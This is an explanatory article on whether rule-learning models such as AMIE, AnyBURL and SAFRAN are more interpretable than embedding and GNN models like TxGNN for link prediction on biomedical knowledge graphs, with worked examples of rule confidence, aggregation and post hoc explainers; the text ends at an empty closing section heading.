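# Are rule-learning models more interpretable than black-box graph models on biomedical knowledge graphs?

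## What is claimed for rule learners, and what would make the claim true?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (aspirin, binds, PTGS2), where PTGS2 is a gene whose protein takes part in inflammation. In a biomedical knowledge graph, the entities include drugs, genes, diseases and symptoms, and each fact is a labelled link between two of them. Knowledge about any one disease is scattered across many databases, and researchers build these graphs to hold it all in one format.

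Every biomedical knowledge graph has gaps, since it can hold only what people have already found out. Link prediction ranks candidate facts that are missing from the graph by how likely they are to be true. A prominent medical use is drug repurposing, the search for other diseases that existing drugs might treat. *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* (Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates of 1.4 billion dollars and about 15 years for bringing a new drug to market. An approved drug already has much of its safety data.

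Some models for this task learn logical rules, and many researchers hold that these models explain their own predictions. Other models turn the graph into vectors of numbers, and the same researchers call them black boxes. This contrast combines several claims about interpretability, and some of them can be true while others are false.

### One prediction, three kinds of answer

Nephrogenic syndrome of inappropriate antidiuresis is a rare disorder in which a mutation in the gene AVPR2 upsets the body's balance of water and sodium. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) queried their model TxGNN for existing drugs that might treat it. Amyl nitrite ranked fifth, with a score of 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1.

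At this point the user has a score and a rank. Even the size of the score is hard to interpret. For Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, for example, TxGNN ranked the acne drug tretinoin first, with a lower score of 0.951.

A rule learner working on the same graph could arrive at amyl nitrite by a rule, which is a statement of the form "head if body":

treats(X,Y) if targets(X,G) and associated(G,D) and associated(H,D) and associated(H,Y)

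Under this rule, drug X may treat disease Y if X targets a gene G with a known role in some other disease D, and D shares a further gene H with Y. The user would also see a grounding, one concrete path in the graph that makes the rule's body true. Here X is amyl nitrite, G is NPR1, D is congestive heart failure and H is AVPR2. The rule comes with a confidence, which is the share of cases satisfying its body where its head is also a known fact.

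A third kind of model would show a walk from amyl nitrite to NPR1, then to congestive heart failure, AVPR2 and finally the disease. The walk looks just like the grounding, but a neural network chose each step.

The rule and the walk are illustrations, but the path is real. Huang and colleagues obtained it from TxGNN's explainer, a separate procedure that looks for the links on which a finished prediction depends. A pharmacologist could therefore see the same four links from all three models. With the rule learner, the links satisfied a written condition and so contributed to the score. With the walking model, they are the route the network took, and what determined each step remains in its weights. With TxGNN, the explainer selected them after the model had produced the score.

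Four kinds of model will come up throughout, and they work as follows.

An embedding model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and each relation, and scores a fact by arithmetic on these vectors. DistMult, for example, scores (drug, treats, disease) by summing drug_k × treats_k × disease_k over all positions k.

A graph neural network (GNN) computes each entity's vector from the vectors of its neighbours, and repeats this over several layers so that information travels further. TxGNN, a GNN, averages the incoming messages separately for each type of relation and adds the averages to the entity's own vector. It then applies DistMult's sum and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

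A rule learner finds rules in the graph and uses them to predict facts. When several rules predict the same fact, it combines their confidences into one score, a step called aggregation.

A path-walking agent is a neural network that learns from rewards to walk from one entity to another. Its developers show the walk to the user as the explanation.

Huang and colleagues published TxGNN's graph and formulas, so anyone can recompute its 0.995 for amyl nitrite. People call TxGNN a black box because the numbers in its calculations have no labels. The sum behind the 0.995, for example, contains no term that stands for heart failure or for AVPR2. Every entity's vector starts out as random numbers, and training does not name any position in it. For diseases with few links, TxGNN also mixes in the vectors of similar diseases, in a proportion of 0.7 × exp(−0.7 × number of links) + 0.2. A disease with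 no links of the relevant kind therefore takes 90% of its vector from other diseases, and a well-connected one takes about 20%.

### Two graphs and two measures of accuracy

Much of the evidence on biomedical graphs comes from a few datasets. Himmelstein and colleagues built Hetionet from public databases for drug repurposing. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) introduced PrimeKG, which has much wider coverage of diseases than Hetionet. The graph behind TxGNN derives from PrimeKG.

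| | Hetionet | TxGNN's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 47,031 | 123,527 |
| Types of entity | 11 | 10 |
| Links | 2,250,197 | 8,063,026 |
| Types of link | 24 | 29 |
| Drugs (in Hetionet, compounds) | 1,552 | 7,957 |
| Diseases | 137 | 17,080 |
| Known drug–disease treatments | 755 | 9,388 |
| Source databases | 29 | 20 |

Chandak and colleagues report 4,050,249 relationships in PrimeKG itself, about half the figure for TxGNN's graph, apparently because each link is counted twice in the larger figure, once in each direction.

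Known treatments are rare in both graphs. Himmelstein and colleagues scored 209,168 compound-disease pairs, of which 755 (0.36%) are known treatments. In TxGNN's graph, 92% of the diseases have no approved drug. This limits which rules can apply. For example, the rule "X may treat Y if X resembles a drug that treats Y" has no grounding for a disease with no known treatment.

A metapath is a path pattern that specifies only the types of entities and relations. Two examples are "compound binds gene, gene associates with disease" and "compound causes side effect, another compound causes the same side effect, that compound treats disease". Himmelstein and colleagues tested all 1,206 metapaths in Hetionet that lead from a compound to a disease in two to four steps. Each of these can serve directly as the body of a rule with "treats" as its head.

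To measure accuracy, researchers hide some known facts from a model and check how high it ranks them. Suppose they hide four treatments, and the model ranks the right answers 1st, 2nd, 5th and 50th. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the mean of 1/rank, here (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.43. Hits@k is the share of right answers in the top k, so Hits@1 is 0.25 and Hits@10 is 0.75. MRR depends mostly on the top few ranks, so moving the last answer from 50th to 10th would add only 0.02.

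These measures have two limits. A treatment that works but hasn't been discovered counts as a mistake when the model ranks it above the hidden one. A model also gets the same score whether it reaches the right drug through an absurd path or through the drug's real mechanism.

### The claim as its proponents make it

DeLong, Fernández Mir and colleagues (2023) surveyed methods that combine neural networks with logic in *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*. They say the major benefit of rule-based approaches is that they are "inherently interpretable", while embedding models, among which they include GNNs, are "often black-box models". In their example from cell signalling, the graph holds the facts that the protein Raf activates MEK and that MEK activates ERK. A rule states that X increases the activity of Z if X activates Y and Y activates Z. Applying the rule to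 these facts shows that Raf increases the activity of ERK, and a reader can check each step by eye.

*Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023), a longer survey not limited to medicine, also argues that users can go back to the rules to see how and why the model made a prediction. Both surveys acknowledge that rule-based methods do not always predict as well as embeddings and struggle with very large graphs.

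Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the view that rule learners are more interpretable in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*. They describe embeddings as hard to interpret and compare embedding models with rule learners such as AnyBURL, which can find, for example, patterns among drugs, genes and symptoms. In a rule learner, they write, the graph, the rules and the new facts are all symbols and "expected to be humanly interpretable". They infer this from the form of the representation and report no test of it. They also say that neither family of models gives more than soft assurances that a predicted link is correct, so the form of a rule does not guarantee that it is true.

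Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the more general argument behind these statements: developers should build interpretable models for decisions that affect people's lives, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be a complete model itself and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

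Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can misdescribe how the model computed them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether people will be arrested again after release from prison. Because race correlates with both in the data, someone could build a second model that uses race and reproduces the first one's predictions quite well. "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then summarize the first model's outputs accurately but misstate how it produced them. The same can happen in a graph, where a drug's target, chemical relatives and side effects tend to be correlated, so several paths could seem to explain one score equally well.

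Rudin adds that experts often know something the database lacks and can correct a transparent model for it. A pharmacologist who knows that a drug never reaches the brain can remove a rule that depends on a protein there, which isn't possible when the model gives only a score.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. This part of the argument applies least well to graphs, because Rudin limits it mainly to structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences. A drug in a knowledge graph has only links, with no ready-made list of features, so a model has to learn which combinations of links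 matter.

How far the 90% example applies depends on the stakes. A wrong explanation at a parole hearing can keep someone in prison. In early drug repurposing, the next step is usually a laboratory test, so a wrong explanation wastes the money spent on that test. Rudin explicitly addresses high-stakes decisions, and choosing compounds to screen has lower stakes than choosing a treatment for a patient.

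Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, apply Rudin's distinction between interpretable models and post hoc explainers to graphs. They define an interpretable model as one that supplies an explanation faithful to its own decision process. A post hoc explainer comes from outside the model and so carries no such guarantee. The definition does not establish which actual models satisfy it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that a model satisfies it by design. Researchers in language processing had treated attention weights, the numbers by which a neural network weighs the parts of its input, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that inherent interpretability is a claim until someone has proved it, and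 that it has to pass the same tests as post hoc explanations.

### Four claims in one

The surveys' case for rule learners contains four separate statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*The rules can be read.* This claim is the easiest to grant, but it depends on how much there is to read. Rudin notes that people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two, and therefore treats sparsity as a useful measure of interpretability for structured data. The rule for amyl nitrite has four conditions, which is within that limit. A prediction that rests on several hundred such rules may exceed it, even though each rule is readable on its own.

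DeLong and colleagues claim in their general survey that a user can find out how and why a rule learner made a prediction. That holds only if the model computed the score from the rules it displays. This seems true by construction for a program that looks up rules and combines their confidences. But the survey also counts neural models such as DRUM as rule learners. These models learn weights for relations, so one has to check whether the rules a person reads off describe the computation.

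One claim for rule learners is that they give reasons that hold in biology. DeLong and colleagues suggest in their biomedical survey that path-based rules could uncover unknown mechanisms of action, the chains of events by which drugs have their effects. Himmelstein and colleagues write that metapaths "naturally correspond to mechanisms of pharmacological efficacy". But their results show that a metapath can predict well without resembling a mechanism. They compared how well each metapath separated treatments from non-treatments in the real network and in shuffled networks, where every entity kept its number of links but the links led elsewhere. "Compound binds gene, gene associates with disease" did 14.5 percentage points better in the real network, and the metapath through shared side effects did 14.0 points better. Only the binding path resembles a mechanism, since drugs are not thought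 to cure through their side effects.

A rule can also be clear but false. DeLong and colleagues point out that two proteins that both bind a third need not bind each other, so a rule that chains "binds" to "binds" would mislead. The links can also be vaguer than they look. Chandak and colleagues merged lists of each drug's targets, enzymes, carriers and transporters into a single set of 26,118 drug–protein interactions. TxGNN's explanation for tretinoin runs partly through albumin, which carries the drug in the blood rather than being a protein the drug acts on.

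One claim is that rule learners help experts make better decisions. DeLong and colleagues expect interpretable models to make clear to clinicians and patients how a decision was reached, and to expose biases from the training data. Only an experiment with people can show whether a pharmacologist who sees the rule behind a prediction picks better drugs.

Which of the four matters most depends on the user. Someone choosing compounds to test in the laboratory mainly needs a reason that is biologically sound, and might not care whether the model used it. An auditor checking whether a model relies on the fact that well-studied drugs have more links needs to know what the model actually computed.

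### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg provide terms that distinguish these claims. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. It is plausible if a knowledgeable person finds it reasonable, whether or not the model used it. It is useful if it helps people do their task better.

Four invented cases show that faithfulness and plausibility vary independently. In each, a model predicts that a drug treats asthma.

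- A rule learner scores the drug by a single rule: the drug binds a receptor, and the receptor has a known role in asthma. The score is that rule's confidence and nothing else. A pharmacologist finds the reason sensible. The explanation is faithful and plausible.
- The same rule learner ranks another drug highly because it causes headaches and an approved asthma drug causes headaches too. Again the score is the rule's confidence. The pharmacologist finds the reason silly. The explanation is faithful but not plausible.
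- An embedding model ranks the receptor-binding drug highly only because that drug and asthma both have a great many links. A separate explainer searches the graph and displays the path through the receptor. The pharmacologist is content, although the score would have been the same without that path. The explanation is plausible but not faithful.
- The embedding model makes the same prediction, and this time the explainer displays a path through headaches that had no influence on the score. The explanation is neither. The pharmacologist may dismiss the drug because of it, and has then judged an argument that the model never used.

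The pharmacologist sees the same receptor path whether it came from the rule learner or from the explainer. That is why Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. An expert's approval shows only that an explanation is plausible. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when someone, such as a judge, relies on it as the model's actual reasoning.

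Plausibility is also different from truth. TxGNN ranked the sleeping pill zolpidem first for Kleefstra syndrome, a genetic disorder with delayed speech and intellectual disability. Huang and colleagues point to case reports in which zolpidem briefly improved speech and alertness in patients with neurological conditions. These reports fall well short of showing that the drug works for this syndrome, but an expert who judged by first impressions would have rejected it because a sedative seems a poor choice for an underactive brain. If a model is valuable because it finds what experts have overlooked, some of its correct reasons will look wrong to them at first.

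An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Better decisions by experts are therefore good evidence that an explanation helps, but they are no evidence that it describes the model.

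Jacovi and Goldberg also see faithfulness as a matter of degree. Because an explanation simplifies the model, one can nearly always find an input for which it fails, so they think it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. This makes Rudin's dilemma less severe, because an explainer that is right 90% of the time may serve well if its users know where it is wrong. It also means that a rule learner's explanations are not automatically faithful. If fifty rules contribute to a score and users see only the strongest, the explanation is partly faithful, and how faithful it is depends on how the model combines the rules.

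## How does a rule learner find rules and score a prediction?

The rule learners AMIE and AnyBURL find and weigh their rules by counting matches in the graph. DRUM instead trains a neural network, fitting its weights by gradient descent.

### AMIE grows rules condition by condition

Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013) introduced AMIE in a paper of the same name. AMIE starts from a bare head such as treats(X,Y) and adds conditions to the body. A new condition can bring in a fresh variable, connect two variables already in the rule, or name a particular entity. A short rule about drug targets would grow like this:

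- treats(X,Y)
- treats(X,Y) if binds(X,G)
- treats(X,Y) if binds(X,G) and associated(G,Y)

The middle line cannot predict anything specific because its body does not restrict Y. AMIE keeps it in a queue to extend later, and outputs a rule only when every variable appears at least twice, as in the last line. That line, the binding rule, is the running example from here on.

The support of a rule is the number of different (X,Y) pairs for which the body holds and the head is already a known fact. If the body of the binding rule holds for 40 drug-disease pairs, and 10 of them are known treatments, the support is 10. A drug-disease pair connected through six different genes still counts once. Galárraga and colleagues count pairs because making a rule longer can increase the number of paths but never the number of pairs. Adding "X causes side effect S", for example, would multiply each drug's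 paths by the number of side effects it has.

If a rule reproduces less than 1% of the known facts of its head relation, AMIE can therefore safely drop it and all its longer versions, which cannot reproduce more. In a graph with Hetionet's 755 known treatments, a rule needs a support of at least 8, so AMIE would keep the binding rule. With the 9,388 treatments in TxGNN's graph, the rule would need a support of 94, and AMIE would discard it. AMIE also does not output a longer rule if its confidence is no higher than that of a shorter version, so every extra condition a reader sees has raised the rule's confidence.

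A cap on rule length limits the search further. By default, AMIE stops at three atoms, the head and two conditions (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024, *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*). At that setting, AMIE cannot find the four-condition rule for amyl nitrite, however well it might predict.

### Two ways to count a rule's mistakes

The binding rule's confidence, as defined so far, is 10/40 = 0.25. Galárraga and colleagues call this measure standard confidence. It counts the other 30 pairs as mistakes, but a typical knowledge graph records no negative facts, and some of the 30 may be undiscovered treatments. If five of them were, the rule would be right in 15/40 = 0.375 of cases. So standard confidence is a lower bound on how often the rule is right, provided the facts in the graph are correct.

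Galárraga and colleagues propose an alternative based on a partial completeness assumption, which says that if the graph lists any use of a drug, it lists all of them. The calculation therefore leaves out pairs whose drug has no listed use and counts the remaining unlisted pairs as mistakes. Suppose only 20 of the 40 pairs involve a drug with a listed use. These 20 include the 10 known treatments, so the partial-completeness confidence is 10/20 = 0.5.

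The choice of measure can change which rule ranks highest. Suppose another rule also holds for 40 pairs, with 12 known treatments, and every drug in those pairs has a known use. Its confidence is 0.3 by either measure, which places it above the binding rule on standard confidence and below it on partial-completeness confidence. A pharmacologist who sees only the top rule would therefore get a different reason for the same prediction, depending on the measure. The two measures could differ widely on biomedical graphs. Hetionet has 1,552 compounds but only 755 treatment links, so at least 797 compounds have no listed use.

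The assumption works well for relations with a single value, such as a person's birthplace. Ławrynowicz and colleagues point out that it is less sound for many-to-many relations. In their small example graph, it implies that Emmanuel Macron speaks no English, because the graph lists only French. "Treats" is also many-to-many. Drug repurposing looks for second uses of drugs that already have one, and partial-completeness confidence counts every unlisted second use as a mistake, as standard confidence does. It is more lenient only for predictions about drugs with no listed use.

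Galárraga and colleagues compared standard confidence with partial-completeness confidence on YAGO2, a graph of general facts about people and places. They checked new predictions against a later version of the graph and, for a sample, against Wikipedia. The 30 rules with the highest standard confidence made 113,000 new predictions, 32% of them correct. The top 30 by partial-completeness confidence made three times as many predictions at comparable precision. Partial-completeness confidence was also closer to the rules' actual precision. Its average error for the 20 most precise rules was 0.32, against 0.76 for standard confidence, though across all rules the gap was smaller, at 0.29 against 0.33. An average error of 0.29 is large for a number between 0 and 1, so confidence seems more useful for ranking rules than as the probability that a given prediction is true.

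### AnyBURL turns sampled paths into rules

AnyBURL works from examples to rules. As Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, it picks a known fact, walks at random from one of the two entities, and replaces entities on the path with variables. Suppose the graph holds treats(salbutamol, asthma), binds(salbutamol, ADRB2) and associated(ADRB2, asthma), where ADRB2 is the gene for the receptor on which the inhaled drug salbutamol acts. A walk from salbutamol through ADRB2 to asthma forms a loop with the known treatment. Replacing all three entities gives the binding rule, and AnyBURL also creates two narrower versions:

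- treats(X, asthma) if binds(X,G) and associated(G, asthma)
- treats(salbutamol, Y) if binds(salbutamol, G) and associated(G,Y)

A walk that ends at ADRB2 gives two more:

- treats(X, asthma) if binds(X, ADRB2)
- treats(X, asthma) if binds(X,G)

A pharmacologist would probably accept ADRB2 binding as a reason. The rule with the unspecified gene G means only that a drug that binds at least one gene may treat asthma. It is just as easy to read, but it gives almost no reason to prefer one drug over another.

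Narrow rules can be useful because their confidence may differ from that of the general rule. They also make up nearly all the rules AnyBURL finds. *SAFRAN* (Ott, Meilicke and Samwald, 2021) ran AnyBURL for 1,000 seconds on each of several benchmark graphs of general knowledge. On YAGO3-10, which has about 1.1 million facts, AnyBURL produced 2,292,308 rules, of which 3,699 (0.16%) were general rules like the binding rule. On FB15k-237, 2.7% of about 2 million rules were general. Nobody will read two million rules. AMIE, run without named entities on YAGO2, a graph similar in size to YAGO3-10, had found 138, which an expert could read in an afternoon.

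AnyBURL divides its running time into short spans, such as one second. It originally started with short paths and moved to longer ones once 99% of the rules found in a span had already been found. Meilicke and colleagues later let it assign more processors to the kinds of path whose new rules reproduce the most known facts, weighted by confidence. The search has no natural end point, so the user sets a time limit and takes the rules found by then. Because the sampling is random, two runs could find different rules for the same prediction, especially rare rules.

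AnyBURL also estimates confidence from a sample of groundings, while AMIE 3, presented in *Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3* (Lajus, Galárraga and Suchanek, 2020), computes it exactly. A sampled estimate can be wrong without any visible sign in the rule. In *Anytime bottom-up rule learning for large-scale knowledge graph completion*, Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2023) found that AnyBURL's earlier sampler could get stuck at an entity with very many links, such as "female", and might then estimate the confidence of a rule about people in general from women alone. They therefore replaced the sampler.

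Rules with few matches need a correction too. A rule that matches only two pairs, both known treatments, has a standard confidence of 1. AnyBURL therefore adds 5 to the denominator, which lowers this rule's confidence to 2/7 = 0.29 and the binding rule's to 10/45 = 0.22. The two-pair rule still ranks higher, despite having much less evidence. Gu, Guan and Missier (2020), in *Towards Learning Instantiated Logical Rules from Knowledge Graphs*, go further by testing rules on held-out facts and discarding those that fit only the training data, a problem they found especially common among narrow rules.

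AnyBURL also requires different variables in a rule to stand for different entities. Without this requirement, in the rule that X treats Y if X and Z share a side effect and Z treats Y, Z could be the same drug as X. Every known treatment by a drug with any side effect would then satisfy the rule's conditions, and the rule would appear to predict facts that it merely repeats. When Meilicke and colleagues applied the requirement to rules for WN18, a dictionary-like graph, only 215 of 2,004 high-confidence rules still passed the thresholds, and the share of right answers ranked first rose from 74% to 94%. AnyBURL does not print the requirement with the rule, so a reader who takes the displayed text literally will understand a slightly different rule from the one AnyBURL applied.

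### Combining rules that agree

To rank drugs for a disease, the program looks up which drugs satisfy the body of each rule. It uses only facts already in the graph, not its own predictions, so each reason for a prediction is a single rule. Several rules usually predict the same fact, so the score also depends on how the program aggregates those rules.

Suppose a drug-disease pair satisfies the binding rule, with confidence 0.25, and a similarity rule (treats(X,Y) if resembles(X,Z) and treats(Z,Y)), with confidence 0.2. By default, AnyBURL takes the maximum, so the pair scores 0.25 and the similarity rule does not affect the score. The main alternative, noisy-or, treats each rule as an independent chance of being right. The binding rule is wrong with probability 0.75 and the similarity rule with probability 0.8, so both are wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the score is 1 − 0.6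 = 0.4. Another drug with a single rule of confidence 0.35 would rank above this one under the maximum but below it under noisy-or.

Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion*, worked out what each method assumes. They read a confidence as the probability that the rule is true, and score a prediction by the probability that at least one of its rules is true. For the two rules above, that is

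0.25 + 0.2 − P(both true).

If the rules are independent, P(both true) is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the score is 0.4, the same as noisy-or. If they are as strongly correlated as their confidences allow, the similarity rule is true only when the binding rule is too. P(both true) is then 0.2, and the score is 0.25, the maximum of the two confidences. Rules that partly overlap should score between 0.25 and 0.4.

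Noisy-or gives too high a score when rules restate the same evidence. A graph compiled from many databases may contain both "binds" and "targets" links for the same drugs and genes. The rule treats(X,Y) if targets(X,G) and associated(G,Y) then largely repeats the binding rule. With a confidence of 0.2, it would raise the score from 0.25 to 0.4, although the pharmacologist has learned nothing new about the drug. Ten such rules, each with a confidence of 0.2, would together give a score of 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. Ott and colleagues give a similar case with three versions of a rule about the languages people speak, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. A single path through the graph can satisfy all three, and noisy-or then gives a score of 0.988.

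Taking the maximum avoids this double counting, but it also means that agreement between unrelated rules doesn't raise the score. A drug that satisfies five unrelated rules of confidence 0.25 gets the same score as a drug that satisfies only one of them.

### How SAFRAN groups redundant rules

SAFRAN, a method by Ott and colleagues, clusters the rules that AnyBURL has learned before scoring predictions. It takes the maximum rule confidence within each cluster and combines these maxima using noisy-or. Redundant rules should then count only once, while independent rules can still jointly raise the score.

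SAFRAN decides whether two rules are redundant by dividing the number of predictions they share by the number that at least one of them makes. Suppose the binding rule predicts 40 pairs, the "targets" version predicts 35, and they share 30. The overlap is 30/(40 + 35 − 30) = 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, SAFRAN puts them in one cluster, which scores max(0.25, 0.2) = 0.25. If a side-effect rule with confidence 0.1 is in another cluster, the final score is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325. Plain noisy-or over all three rules would give 0.46.

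This measure understates how much a narrow rule repeats a general one. An asthma-only version of the binding rule might predict just 4 of the 40 pairs that the general rule predicts. All four predictions are redundant, yet the overlap is only 4/40 = 0.1. Ott and colleagues therefore allow a separate threshold for each combination of rule types, each relation and each direction of the query. SAFRAN searches for the thresholds that give the best ranking on held-out facts.

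The clusters thus depend on accuracy and overlap, and may not match what an expert would call one reason. If drugs that bind a disease's genes also tend to reverse its gene activity, two separate experimental arguments could land in one cluster, and their agreement would not raise the score. Some clusters are also too large to read. On YAGO3-10, 787,452 of one relation's 884,196 rules fell into a single cluster. Ott and colleagues argue that clusters make explanations easier to understand, but say that the quality of the clusters needs closer study.

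### Aggregation since SAFRAN

Betz and colleagues tested a simpler compromise: apply noisy-or only to the few strongest rules behind each prediction. With one rule this equals the maximum, and with all of them it is ordinary noisy-or. They applied several methods to the same AnyBURL rules, with these results on two of their four graphs:

| Aggregation | MRR on FB15k-237 | MRR on YAGO3-10 | Running time on FB15k-237 |
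|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, ties left unresolved | 0.321 | 0.477 | 1.1 minutes |
| Maximum, ties broken by the next rule | 0.331 | 0.566 | 3.1 minutes |
| Noisy-or over all rules | 0.333 | 0.456 | 5.4 minutes |
| Noisy-or over the top five | 0.347 | 0.560 | 1.5 minutes |
| SAFRAN | 0.357 | 0.564 | about 24 hours |

Using only the top five rules beats using all of them on both graphs, which suggests that much of what the weaker rules add is redundant. But the result depends on the rule set. With the smaller sets from AMIE 3, noisy-or over all rules scored higher than the top five on FB15k-237 (0.284 against 0.273).

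Several methods from 2025 use only a few strong rules. *CountTRuCoLa* (2025), a learner for facts that change over time, also limits noisy-or to the top rules and reduces each rule's confidence according to its rank. With a decay factor of 0.5, the running example becomes 1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.325. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Hyperedge Forecasting* (2025) offers both noisy-or and the maximum with tie-breaking, so the choice between them remains unsettled. *MPRM* (2025) uses the sum or the maximum over the top rules, because applying all of them takes too much computation. It multiplies each rule's confidence by the chance that a random walk along the rule's path from the drug ends at the disease. A drug that binds fifty genes would then typically get a lower score for each disease than a drug that binds one.

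Other methods let a rule's weight vary with the query. *SLogic* (2025) trains a function to score each rule's relevance from the part of the graph around the query entity. *SLogic* also stores a Wilson score for each rule, which is more cautious than confidence when the rule has few matches. *RAHC* (2026), which predicts facts about how to synthesise materials, compares two designs on the same set of matching rules. One gives each rule a fixed reliability for all queries. The other uses an attention mechanism that compares a vector for the query with a vector for each rule to set new weights for each query, with reliability only as a starting point.

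Query-dependent weights make sense in medicine, where shared side effects might be informative for one class of drugs and useless for another. But they also make the model harder to interpret. In the attention design of *RAHC*, a reader can still see which rules matched and what each one predicts. The reader can't see why one rule got a weight of 0.6 and another 0.05, because the weights depend on learned vectors with no labels, as an embedding model's scores do.

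### What a reader can take from a score

*Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, a tutorial by AnyBURL developers Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, calls the predictions of rule-based methods "fully interpretable" because a readable rule always gives the reason. OpenBioLink's *LinkExplorer*, a public website, displays SAFRAN's explanations for predictions on Hetionet and two other biomedical graphs. How well "fully interpretable" describes a prediction depends mostly on how the method aggregates the rules.

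Under the maximum, if the binding rule gives a drug its 0.25, then that rule, its confidence and one grounding fully explain the score, and deleting every weaker rule would not change it. The drug's rank can still depend on other rules, because AnyBURL breaks ties by comparing the next-strongest rules. Ties are likely in the running example, where all 30 unlisted pairs score at least 0.25. Betz and colleagues report that tie-breaking alone raised the MRR on YAGO3-10 from 0.477 to 0.566. So one drug often ranks above another because of a rule that had no effect on either score.

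When several rules apply, no single rule fully explains a noisy-or score, because each one changes the product. Each rule's contribution can still be calculated exactly by taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. In the running example, the binding rule accounts for ln 0.75 / ln 0.6 = 56% of the total and the similarity rule for 44%. This breakdown is of little help when there are many weak rules. AnyBURL keeps rules with confidences as low as 0.0001 if they reproduce at least two known facts. Three hundred rules with a confidence of 0.01 each would give a score of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95, and removing any one of them would change it by about 0.0005. An expert could check every rule and still have no short explanation for the drug's high score. Limiting noisy-or to the top five rules keeps the full explanation within the seven or so items that, according to Rudin, people can handle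 at once.

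## What can be learned about a black-box graph model's reasons after training?

Unlike a rule learner's score, an embedding model's score breaks down into unlabelled numbers instead of readable rules. Post hoc explainers try to trace these numbers back to facts about drugs, genes and diseases.

### Why the arithmetic contains no reasons

Here is DistMult's calculation with vectors of only three positions and invented numbers:

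| Position | Drug | Treats | Disease | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.68 |

The products add up to 3.43, and TxGNN's last step, 1/(1 + exp(−sum)), turns that into a score of 0.97. Position 3 supplies 49% of the sum, but it has no label and its numbers have no fixed scale. Doubling every entity's number at position 3 and dividing every relation's number there by four would leave every score unchanged (2.4 × 0.5 × 1.4 is still 1.68). TxGNN's score of 0.995 for amyl nitrite corresponds to a sum of about 5.3 over all 512 positions in its vectors.

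In a GNN, the entity vectors themselves depend on the graph. One round of TxGNN's update is

new vector of i = old vector of i + Σ_r [average over neighbours j of (W_r × old vector of j)]

The sum runs over the types of relation r, the average covers all neighbours j that have relation r to i, and W_r is a matrix of learned weights for that relation. Each product W_r × (old vector of j) is a message. Suppose vectors are single numbers and a drug's old value is 1. The messages from its two target genes are 2 and 4, and those from its three side effects are −2, −1 and 0. The averages are 3 and −1, so the drug's new value is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If the drug instead had one target gene, with a message of 3, its new value would be the same. The new value therefore doesn't show which genes contributed to it, and the next round mixes it into the values of the drug's neighbours.

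### Removing facts from the training data

Deleting binds(salbutamol, ADRB2) from the graph after training doesn't change DistMult's score for salbutamol and asthma, because the score is calculated only from the trained vectors. The fact affected those vectors during training, so measuring its influence directly would mean deleting it, retraining the model and comparing the scores. Each of the other candidate facts would require another retraining.

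*Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) introduced Kelpie, a method that needs less computation. Kelpie creates a stand-in for salbutamol that has all of the drug's facts except the one under test. It then trains only the stand-in's vector and checks how far the prediction weakens. Kelpie gives two kinds of explanation. A necessary explanation is a set of training facts without which the model would no longer make the prediction. A sufficient explanation is a set of facts that, if added to other entities, would lead the model to make the same prediction for them. For example, a link to ADRB2 would be sufficient if adding it to other drugs made the model rank them first for asthma too.

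Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024) point out known problems with the way Kelpie filters candidate facts. A fact that the filter drops can't appear in the explanation, however much the model depended on it.

Removal tests are harder to interpret when links are redundant. If a drug binds two receptors involved in asthma, and either link is enough for a high score, removing one link at a time leaves the score high, so both look irrelevant. This problem is probably common in biomedical graphs because they are dense. Hetionet has about 48 links per entity, compared with 19 in FB15k-237 and 2 in WN18RR.

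### Explaining embeddings with rules

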